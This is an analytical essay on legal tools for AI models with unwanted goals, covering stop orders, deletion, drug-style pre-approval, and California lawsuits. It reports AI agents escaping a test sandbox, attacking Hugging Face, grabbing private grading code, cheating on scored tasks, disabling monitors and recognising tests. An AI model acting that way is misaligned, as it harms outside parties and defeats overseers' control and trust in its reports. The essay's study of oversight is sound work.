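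The problem now arises with trained systems such as self-driving cars. In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued two safety recalls on the same day and had no fix yet for one of them, Carscoops reported. Earlier that month California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. A restriction like this can reduce a risk while engineers look for a repair, provided the dangerous situations are easy to identify. Freeways are, but a developer may not be able to identify the tasks in which an agent will cheat.

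### Does leaving the market count as compliance?

A developer that cannot meet a standard may complain that the law demands the impossible. The natural reply is that it can stop selling the model. The US Supreme Court rejected that reply in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), but its reason would seldom help an AI developer.

Karen Bartlett took a generic version of the painkiller sulindac and developed a rare skin reaction that left her severely disfigured and nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million. Mutual, the manufacturer, argued that it could not have made the drug safer. Federal law required a generic drug to have the same active ingredients and label as the brand-name version. Sulindac was also chemically too simple to redesign, according to Justia's *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett*.

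The appeals court thought Mutual could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling sulindac in New Hampshire, or by paying the few patients it injured. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, calling the argument "incompatible with our pre-emption jurisprudence", according to SCOTUSblog's *Details* (2013). Pre-emption is the principle that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. A company can nearly always avoid such a conflict by no longer selling the product, so if that counted as obeying both laws, federal law would hardly ever override state law on this ground.

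Mutual won *Bartlett* because federal law forbade the changes that state law demanded, not because it could not fix the drug. The drug's chemistry mattered only because it ruled out one way of complying with both laws. No federal law forbids an AI developer from retraining its model, adding a filter or strengthening a warning. A developer that fails to remove a goal only because it does not know how therefore cannot rely on *Bartlett*. That could change if Congress required approval for AI models and barred developers from altering an approved model without permission.

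The four dissenting judges accepted that Mutual could have stopped selling. Even under the majority's view, the federal government could itself have withdrawn the drug.

An agency may lack the power to withdraw a popular product. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes under its general powers to regulate drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). It reasoned that the agency's findings about the danger would require it to ban cigarettes, because nobody could make them safe. Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so the Court concluded that Congress had never meant to give the agency authority over them.

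Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009 but did not allow it to ban all cigarettes or require manufacturers to cut nicotine to zero. An agency that tries to withdraw a widely used AI model under a general safety law may face the objection that legislators did not intend to give it that power. Legislators who want the agency to have it should say so explicitly.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

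Perez had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used a fixed procedure where the models disagreed. After he excluded incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained.

In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 stops came from:

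- companies' own decisions, such as withdrawing a product (76);
- government agencies (58);
- courts (41);
- platforms and cloud providers that cut off access (34);
- automatic cut-offs inside the system (32).

The 80% figure does not mean that officials should have halted 972 products. In some incidents the harm was over before anyone could act, and Perez did not count a later withdrawal as a stop. The database also mainly contains things that went wrong and became public, so it probably misses many harms that someone quietly prevented.

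Perez then asked what would have made a stop possible. In 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody already had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop, or nobody had built the technology for one.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By kind of harm** | | | |
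| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By kind of system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Overall, authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The first figure depends heavily on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and other fabricated media as a failure of law, although he accepted that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. Before he resolved their differences, the two language models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible.

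The last row mostly reflects vehicles and robots, so it doesn't show that new legal powers would do little about software agents. Of the 30 agents for which technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. A car that fails to see a lorry needs better detection within seconds, which no court order can supply. But a developer that has found an unwanted goal in a model on its own servers can usually switch the model off, so the important question is who has the authority to make the developer do so.

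### Who can order a stop

Few laws give anyone this authority. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system while it is running.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The people who oversee the system for the company using it decide whether to press the button, and no public authority can press it for them. South Korean agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, though a firm may refuse for good cause. Vietnamese authorities can require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident.

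The most useful existing power over a model with an unwanted goal may be in another part of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider could comply without changing the model's weights. But it might refuse and pay the fine if the model earned more than that in Europe, so the order's effect would depend largely on whether the Commission could fine it again for continuing to refuse.

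The United States has no AI-specific law authorizing bans, recalls or orders to stop, which is why the government used export controls against Fable 5. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents but give no official the power to halt a model. Courts can issue injunctions under other laws, and campaign groups in California have asked for one against Anthropic and its rivals.

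Congress has two bills before it that would go much further:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents, according to Perez.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, Reason reported in November 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it that September.

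The Kill Switch Act would let officials respond to a particular system. The superintelligence bill would ban any system with certain traits, so a developer that found one of these traits in its system and could not remove it would have to abandon the system. Legislators' definitions of the traits would therefore determine which systems are banned. Reason's article argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

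A law or order also has to specify which activity must stop. Ending sales would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during an internal test. Ending internal use would not necessarily end training. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security requirements, but it isolated the model and continued developing it.

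### Ordering a firm to delete a model

Deletion looks like the most complete way to stop a model, and the FTC has ordered it in several cases about data. In 2021 the agency found that Everalbum, a photo app, had trained facial recognition models on its users' photographs without proper consent. Deleting only the photographs would have left the company with the models, so the FTC gave it 90 days to destroy those as well.

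The pharmacy chain Rite Aid received a similar order in 2024. It had to delete photographs and videos collected for its facial-recognition system, along with any models derived from them. The order also banned it from using such systems in its shops for five years. Without such a ban, a firm can delete one harmful model and install another.

In both cases, officials relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted everything. An inspector who watches a firm erase a model's weights cannot know whether a copy remains elsewhere. Further training can also change a copied model enough to make it hard to recognise. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and an order against the developer does not bind them.

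Deletion suits a model that a firm built from data it had no right to use, because keeping the model would let the firm profit from its wrongdoing. It is less suited to a model with an unwanted goal, because the developer still has the training method and tasks that produced the goal and could unknowingly train another model with the same fault. Deletion also destroys evidence. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 right after the incident the model caused, the company could not have rerun the model and corrected its first account of what happened.

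A court that fears further harm could instead order the developer to take the model out of service and keep a secure copy for investigators. That copy could be stolen or misused, but inspectors can more easily check who has access to a known copy than prove that no copies exist.

### What stopping costs

Stopping a product that is safer than its alternatives can make people less safe. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. If that is right, human drivers would have had about 100 injury crashes for every 18 in Waymo's cars over the same distance. An official who took every Waymo off the road because of one fault would need to be confident that the fault was serious enough to outweigh the extra crashes with people driving.

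The effect of withdrawing an AI model also depends on what customers use instead. By Gray Swan's figures, if an order withdrew Google's Gemini 4 Neon and its customers moved to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating would fall by 90%. If they moved to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would rise nearly eightfold. A regulator could avoid that increase by applying the same limit to every developer. But it can usually bind only firms within its jurisdiction, and a strict limit in one country may send customers to developers elsewhere.

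A stop that covers a whole industry avoids some of this switching but also stops firms whose products are safe. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and he cites an estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs. The judge's objection would also apply to halting every AI model because one has an unwanted goal, unless regulators had reason to think the others shared it.

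An abrupt halt can be dangerous. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, shut down its locomotive. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Abruptly stopping an AI agent that manages a hospital's supplies or part of a power grid could also be dangerous, so its developer should plan in advance how people will take over.

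#### When the cost is worth paying

In the earlier example of a developer that deploys six units of a model under strict liability, society gains $180 million a year even without a precaution that reduces the harm. A stop order would forfeit that gain, but it would give the developer a stronger reason to find such a precaution. Under strict liability, finding one is worth $101.25 million a year to the developer. If a regulator halted the model until the developer found one, it would be worth $281.25 million a year, because the developer would otherwise earn nothing.

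The stop would benefit society on balance only if it shortened the search for a precaution by at least 64% (180 divided by 281.25). A developer that would need five years to find the precaution while still selling the model would have to find it within 1.8 years. That would be hard, especially for a developer that has just lost its income. If no precaution exists, the loss continues for as long as the stop lasts.

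The case for stopping is far stronger when the model does more harm than good. Liability may not prevent the release of a model like the $2 billion one in the earlier example, because the developer has too little to lose. A stop order does not depend on the developer being able to pay for a catastrophe. If the developer disobeys, a court can fine it or hold its managers in contempt without waiting for a catastrophe.

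### When may the model come back?

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established the full cause. The American regulator let it fly again in November 2020, on condition that a software change, new training and other specified corrections were in place first. Perez points out that AI law has no counterpart to this sequence. None of the provisions he examined fully specifies when a system may resume operating.

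A temporary stop becomes permanent if the firm cannot meet the condition for ending it. Boeing could meet its condition because its engineers could identify the faulty system and change it. If a regulator required an AI developer to prove that it had removed an unwanted goal, no known method would let it do so, and the model would never return. Fable 5 came back quickly because the government was concerned about a particular way of bypassing its safeguards, and Anthropic could test whether its new classifier blocked that bypass.

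A regulator could instead set a maximum rate of serious misbehaviour with safeguards in place, and have an independent body secretly test whether the model stays below it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test runs without a serious failure. The tests would also have to be realistic enough that the model did not recognise them. Because the model might still have the goal after passing, the regulator could at first allow it back only for a few customers and for tasks where a failure would do limited damage. It could order another stop if the model behaved worse in real use than in the tests.

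## Approval before sale and limits on use

Drug regulators routinely approve products with faults that nobody can remove. A drug's side effects often come from the same molecule as its benefits, so removing them would mean making a different drug. Regulators therefore consider whether the benefits outweigh the harms, for which patients and under what conditions, rather than requiring the drug to be harmless.

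### How thalidomide returned

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and it harmed about 10,000 babies, many of whom had missing or malformed limbs. At the time, a company could sell a new drug in America 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, repeatedly found the application incomplete. Each finding restarted the 60 days, and the drug was still unapproved when news of the birth defects arrived from Europe.

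In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. A company must now show that a drug works and is safe enough, and cannot sell it until the FDA agrees. Before trying a new drug on people, a company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. The first trial typically involves 20 to 100 people, and the last ones up to about 3,000. If the FDA then approves the drug, it also approves the label, which lists the drug's uses and warnings.

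The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for a blood cancer. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as ever, so the FDA restricted its distribution:

- Doctors and pharmacies need certification, and patients have to enrol.
- A woman who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts, weekly tests for the first month, and further tests every two or four weeks.
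- Unless she abstains from sex, she must use two forms of contraception from four weeks before treatment until four weeks after it.
- Men must use condoms, because the drug gets into semen.
- A prescription lasts at most 28 days and does not renew automatically.

The rules on thalidomide protect a fetus, which gains nothing from the drug. An AI agent that may harm people who don't use it is therefore more like thalidomide than like most other drugs.

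Such restrictions do not always work well. Since 2006, a similar American programme called iPLEDGE has restricted the use of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. In one large Californian health system, about three in every 1,000 courses taken by women who could conceive exposed a fetus to the drug, hardly fewer than under the looser earlier programme.

Trials also miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 people will have it. Companies must therefore report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, and the FDA can require more studies, change the label or withdraw its approval.

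Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, went through most of this sequence. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and its makers suspended sales three months later because some patients developed a rare brain infection. The same drug returned in 2006 with restricted distribution. Researchers later found that a blood test could identify patients at much lower risk. Doctors could then prevent some of the harm by choosing patients better, without changing the drug.

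### The same steps for an AI model

The table compares these steps with the rules for AI. The European column covers the most capable general-purpose models and assumes the developer has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Step | American drug law | American AI law | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | The FDA can block a trial on people | The developer decides | The developer decides, after assessing the risks |
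| Sale | The FDA must approve | The developer decides | The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| Warnings | The FDA approves the label | Large developers publish their own reports | The developer reports to the Commission |
| Restricted distribution | The FDA can require it | The developer decides | The Commission can order it |
| Monitoring | Serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days | Critical incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
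| Withdrawal | The FDA can withdraw approval | No general power | The Commission can order it |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, contains the rule most like a drug regulator's decision. A developer that signs the code must define in advance how much of each serious risk it will accept, including the risk of losing control of a model. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess them again.

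A developer that cannot remove an unwanted goal from its model could follow this rule, because safeguards and restrictions count toward compliance. But the developer sets the limit and decides whether its model is within it, as if a drug company approved its own drug and sent the file to the regulator. The code usually requires outside evaluators as well, and the Commission can intervene if it disagrees. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the AI Act.

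#### California's independent verifiers

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, a law on outside testing. It requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organizations may take payment from the developers they assess, but the amount cannot depend on the result.

The law explicitly says that no developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework." An earlier version would have created a state commission and directed the state to write minimum safety standards. Legislators removed both provisions in August, according to a letter from BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

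The law may still matter in court, because an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant, though not decisive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. BSA objected that developers would feel pressure to get audits just to defend themselves. That pressure may be the law's most useful effect, but only if the audits are good. BSA also complained that auditors need no minimum experience or independent validation of their methods, which is a fair criticism given that nobody has a dependable test for unwanted goals.

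### Who can refuse

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal testing system. OpenAI's would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. This is weaker than the law Kelsey worked under, which let the FDA refuse an application before the deadline.

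According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed having qualified outsiders test models and letting a government agency block or withdraw them. Quartz (2026) reported that penalties would depend on a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in November, proposing legislation based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the most advanced models progress. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training and internal use as well as its sale. Amodei wants the government to follow a "well-defined administrative process" when it blocks a model, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules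 as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The lack of such a process was a common complaint about the order that took Fable 5 off the market.

The speed limit might be a waiting period. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. These steps disadvantage Anthropic, but it can reverse them at any time. Amodei himself argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

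#### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. It cancelled the release in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and one of whether it reported its own actions properly.

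In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary as cheating, so its result is relevant to the first weakness, but less relevant to whether the model reports its actions honestly.

This is good evidence that a developer can refuse to release a model without losing years. A drug company may lose a decade of work when a drug fails its final trials, whereas OpenAI had a successor on sale in about two months. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and decided that the model had not met it. Under current American laws, it could have lowered that standard, as long as it kept to its published framework and did not mislead anyone. A developer with less money or a stronger rival might have done so.

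### The defence for unavoidably unsafe products

American tort law has a category for products like thalidomide. Comment k of the *Restatement*, which Wyeth relied on in the Redux case, calls them "unavoidably unsafe". It exempts sellers from strict liability if they give proper warnings and the product's value justifies the risk. It also covers some new drugs whose safety nobody can yet be sure of, if the experience so far justifies selling them.

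States disagree about how widely comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies. California's Supreme Court decided in 1988 that it protects the makers of all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design. Most other states that have adopted it look at each drug separately, and commonly ask whether a safer alternative could have done the same job.

An AI developer would have a weaker case than a drug maker if it argued that its model's unwanted goal is this kind of fault. Every company that makes a drug has the same problem with side effects, because they come from the molecule. But a model's goal comes from one developer's training, and a rival may have trained a model that does the same work and misbehaves far less. If so, a court that asks about alternatives would find that model.

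Drug companies also earned this protection partly by submitting to FDA approval. Legislators who gave AI developers the same protection without an approval system would be dropping a condition that helped justify it.

### Where a model differs from a drug

Doctors and patients can tell that they are in a drug trial, so researchers often conceal from both who is getting the real drug. With AI, researchers have to conceal the trial from the product itself because, unlike a drug, a model can sometimes detect a test and behave better during it. Evaluators could make tests harder to detect by building them from records of real work, with private details removed.

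The product may also change after approval. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it makes a major change to how it manufactures a drug. AI developers retrain models, rewrite the models' instructions and connect them to new tools, sometimes within weeks. Any sensible approval system would have required a new review of the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but reviewing every small change would be unworkable. The regulator would have to define which changes need review, and retraining the weights or giving an agent new powers are obvious candidates.

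#### Uses that nobody can list

The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases. But a general-purpose model can write a poem, diagnose a boiler fault and run a company's accounts, so no regulator could weigh its benefits and risks for each use.

The difference is smaller than it seems, because American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has not approved, and about a fifth of prescriptions are for such uses. The system allows this because a trained person decides whether the drug suits the patient. Most people who use an AI model have no trained person to decide whether it suits them.

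A regulator could instead limit what a model can do. It cannot list every task an agent might receive, but it can specify which computers the agent may reach, whether the agent can spend money, and which actions need a person's approval. An agent that can draft a payment but not send it cannot steal money by itself, whatever its goal or task. The regulator could also certify customers, as with thalidomide. For example, it could let a company give an agent wider powers only after the company shows that it can supervise one.

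These limits don't prevent harm done through words alone, such as encouraging a user's delusions. They also work only if the agent stays within its permissions, so somebody has to enforce them from outside the model.

### Models that nobody sells

Approval before sale does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that in November 2026 many employees at the two companies thought the most powerful models there could not be released safely. Both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones.

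Such a model can affect the outside world even if it has no customers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The method needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

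A rule that covered only sales could make matters worse by leaving the most dangerous models with the least supervision. A developer whose model failed the tests could keep it and use it for research, where fewer outsiders would see what it did.

Drug law avoids this gap because a company needs FDA clearance before it tests an experimental drug on anyone, including its own staff. The equivalent for AI would be clearance before a developer first uses a powerful new model internally. The developer might start with a few agents on isolated computers and add more only if they behaved well, much as drug trials grow from dozens of people to thousands. Amodei's plan includes most of what this would require. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. The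 EU's code mentions the use of a model as well as its sale, but the AI Act mainly covers products that reach the market, so it is less clear how far it applies to purely internal models.

### Delay, cost and capture

The FDA aims to review an ordinary application for a new drug in about a year. At that pace, developers would have replaced many AI models before the regulator approved them, and people would lose whatever good the models could have done in the meantime.

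But drug trials are slow largely because patients take months or years to get better or worse. An evaluator with enough computers can run 300,000 tests of a model at the same time. Interpreting the results and investigating strange ones takes longer. The embedded evaluators would let a regulator shorten the wait by starting its tests during training.

Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, doubts that such oversight is affordable. He notes that METR, an independent evaluator, needed the equivalent of $400,000 in AI usage to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone. That is a lot for a small non-profit, but OpenAI paid the bill, and a major drug trial typically costs around $20 million. His other objection, that he thinks laws of this kind go out of date almost at once, is harder to answer. Legislators could leave the tests to an agency that can revise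 them, but Khan warns that such an agency is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Her answer is the ordinary American procedure for binding rules, in which the agency consults the public and gives reasons for each change, though this slows revision as well as making the agency harder for companies to control.

Large companies may also welcome expensive rules because they keep competitors out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and said big laboratories could absorb its fixed costs while businesses with many small custom models could not. Khan similarly describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth for start-ups that reach the frontier.

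A high threshold would spare nearly all small developers, though VandeHei and Allen note that small models carry risks too, especially if people can download and alter them. For companies that cross the threshold, the government could pay for the tests or charge according to revenue. The FDA gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, but it can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

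#### Approval with weak tests

Khan points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Critics can reasonably ask what an approval would mean if the test behind it is poor.

Suppose that 10 of the next 100 models have a dangerous goal. A good test catches eight of them, so two reach customers. A test that models often recognise catches only three, so seven get through, which is still fewer than with no test. But if customers trust approved models and use them twice as much, those seven will do as much harm as 14 would have done, or 40% more than with no test.

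Weak tests are therefore a reason to approve models only for a few customers and with limited powers, and to make each approval expire unless the developer renews it with new evidence. They are a poor reason to have no approval system. The FDA had to decide about thalidomide in 1960 with much weaker evidence than it would demand today, and Kelsey protected thousands of families by refusing to treat the company's missing data as evidence of safety. A regulator that applied her rule to every unwanted goal would approve no models, because no developer can prove that a goal is absent. But it could reasonably apply the rule to measured rates of serious misbehaviour, and require the developer to produce the evidence before selling or using the model.

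## Two California lawsuits over uncontrolled AI agents

OpenAI needed no outside approval for the experimental models whose agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Two lawsuits followed in California. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups asked a judge to stop OpenAI and four other developers from building more capable AI. Four days later, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone and asked for changes in how the company operates.

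Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits argue mainly that the companies cannot control their systems, and Bonta argues mainly that OpenAI chose not to take precautions. These are allegations. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit and no defendant had answered it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

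### The break-in

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be cut off from the outside world. METR, which investigated the attack, found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Bonta uses similar figures, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. That fits Anthropic's finding that a model trained on tasks it can cheat on may attack other systems to get a better score.

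OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. The company announced the incident on 21 July.

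Agents also targeted OpenAI's own computers. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code.

### The nonprofits' case for a halt

The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow nonprofit plaintiffs allege that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems" and do not fully understand how those systems work. They cite further incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. The news reports they cite attribute the first two incidents to OpenAI's agents and the other two to Anthropic's. None of the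 four involves Google, Meta or SpaceX, which are also defendants.

The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk spoke of "civilization destruction". A company will find it awkward to argue in court that its chief executive was wrong. But most of these remarks are guesses about future systems, and Sam Altman made his in 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI. The remarks help show that the companies knew of a danger but are weak evidence of its size.

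The plaintiffs want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best it had on the day of the complaint. The second would stop AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

Before a judge considers either order, the nonprofits have to show that they may sue. A private plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. The groups claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, since California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis in 2023.

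### The Attorney General's case for better precautions

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could be destructive or deceptive, and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but, he alleges, deliberately leaves them off or removes them during training and experiments. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed first.

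The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without those details. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in a thousand tests but very rare in 100 million, although even one could do great damage. It is also unclear how many of the 80 resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many ended inside OpenAI's own network.

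Bonta claims that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safety or health. California courts decide what is unreasonable mainly by comparing the seriousness of the harm with the usefulness of the conduct. The nuisance claim partly avoids the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over negligence, because a court can find a nuisance without first naming a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

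He asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. California's penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The limit would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $25 billion if it counted a misleading assurance to each of 10 million Californians, though a judge would have wide discretion to set a lower amount. Profits would be even harder to calculate because nobody bought the experimental models. The court would have to estimate how much a later product earned because of unsafe tests.

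### Orders OpenAI could obey

Most of Bonta's allegations concern decisions that OpenAI could reverse. The table lists a possible court order for each, though he may ask for different ones.

| Order | What OpenAI would do | How the court could check | What risk would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate tests | Run dangerous tests on computers with no route to the internet | Outside specialists try to get out | Ways out that the specialists miss |
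| Monitor tests | Put monitors where agents cannot reach them, with staff who can stop a test at any hour | Staged escapes, unannounced and timed | Harm before anyone reacts, and agents that hide their actions |
| Keep safeguards on | Remove them only in isolated tests, and record every exception | Compare the record with a sample of tests | Harm that the safeguards miss |
| Slow down | Test a stronger model only after outsiders approve the test environment | Compare the date of approval with the first test | Weaknesses that the outsiders miss |
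| Hand over records | List every known loss of control and report new ones quickly | Compare the list with computer logs and victims' records | Incidents that nobody noticed |

A judge has no staff to stage an escape, so would probably appoint an independent monitor at OpenAI's expense. The monitor's work would resemble the FTC's checks on Amazon's sign-up pages but require far more skill.

Isolation would be less convenient for OpenAI, because agents often download software as they work, but it would prevent the most harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a previously unknown flaw, and no developer can promise to find every flaw in a sandbox that has some connection to the internet. But a developer can run its most dangerous tests on machines with no connection.

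How well a firm monitors its agents depends partly on what it chooses to do and partly on what it is able to do. OpenAI could have watched its agents more closely in July. But according to Boone, it has since reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An order that required only "monitoring" could leave in place monitors that the agents can disable.

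The safeguards need a narrow exception for security tests. These tests are meant to show what a model can do when it tries to attack something, and a filter that blocks attacks would spoil them. Anthropic also ran its models without the usual filters in the security exercises that went wrong. If a court banned unfiltered testing everywhere, developers would learn less about dangerous abilities before release. Allowing it only in isolated tests would preserve most of that knowledge.

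The deception claim would be the easiest for OpenAI to satisfy, because the company could just stop saying that its tests are under strict control. The public would then be better informed about the tests, but the tests would be just as dangerous.

#### How much these orders would prevent

Suppose a developer runs a million agent tests a month, and the agent tries to attack an outside computer in one test in 10,000, or 100 times a month. If isolation stops 95 of those attacks and monitoring stops four of the other five, one attack a month succeeds instead of 100. These safeguards don't change the agents' tendency to attack, so if the developer runs ten times as many tests, ten attacks a month will succeed.

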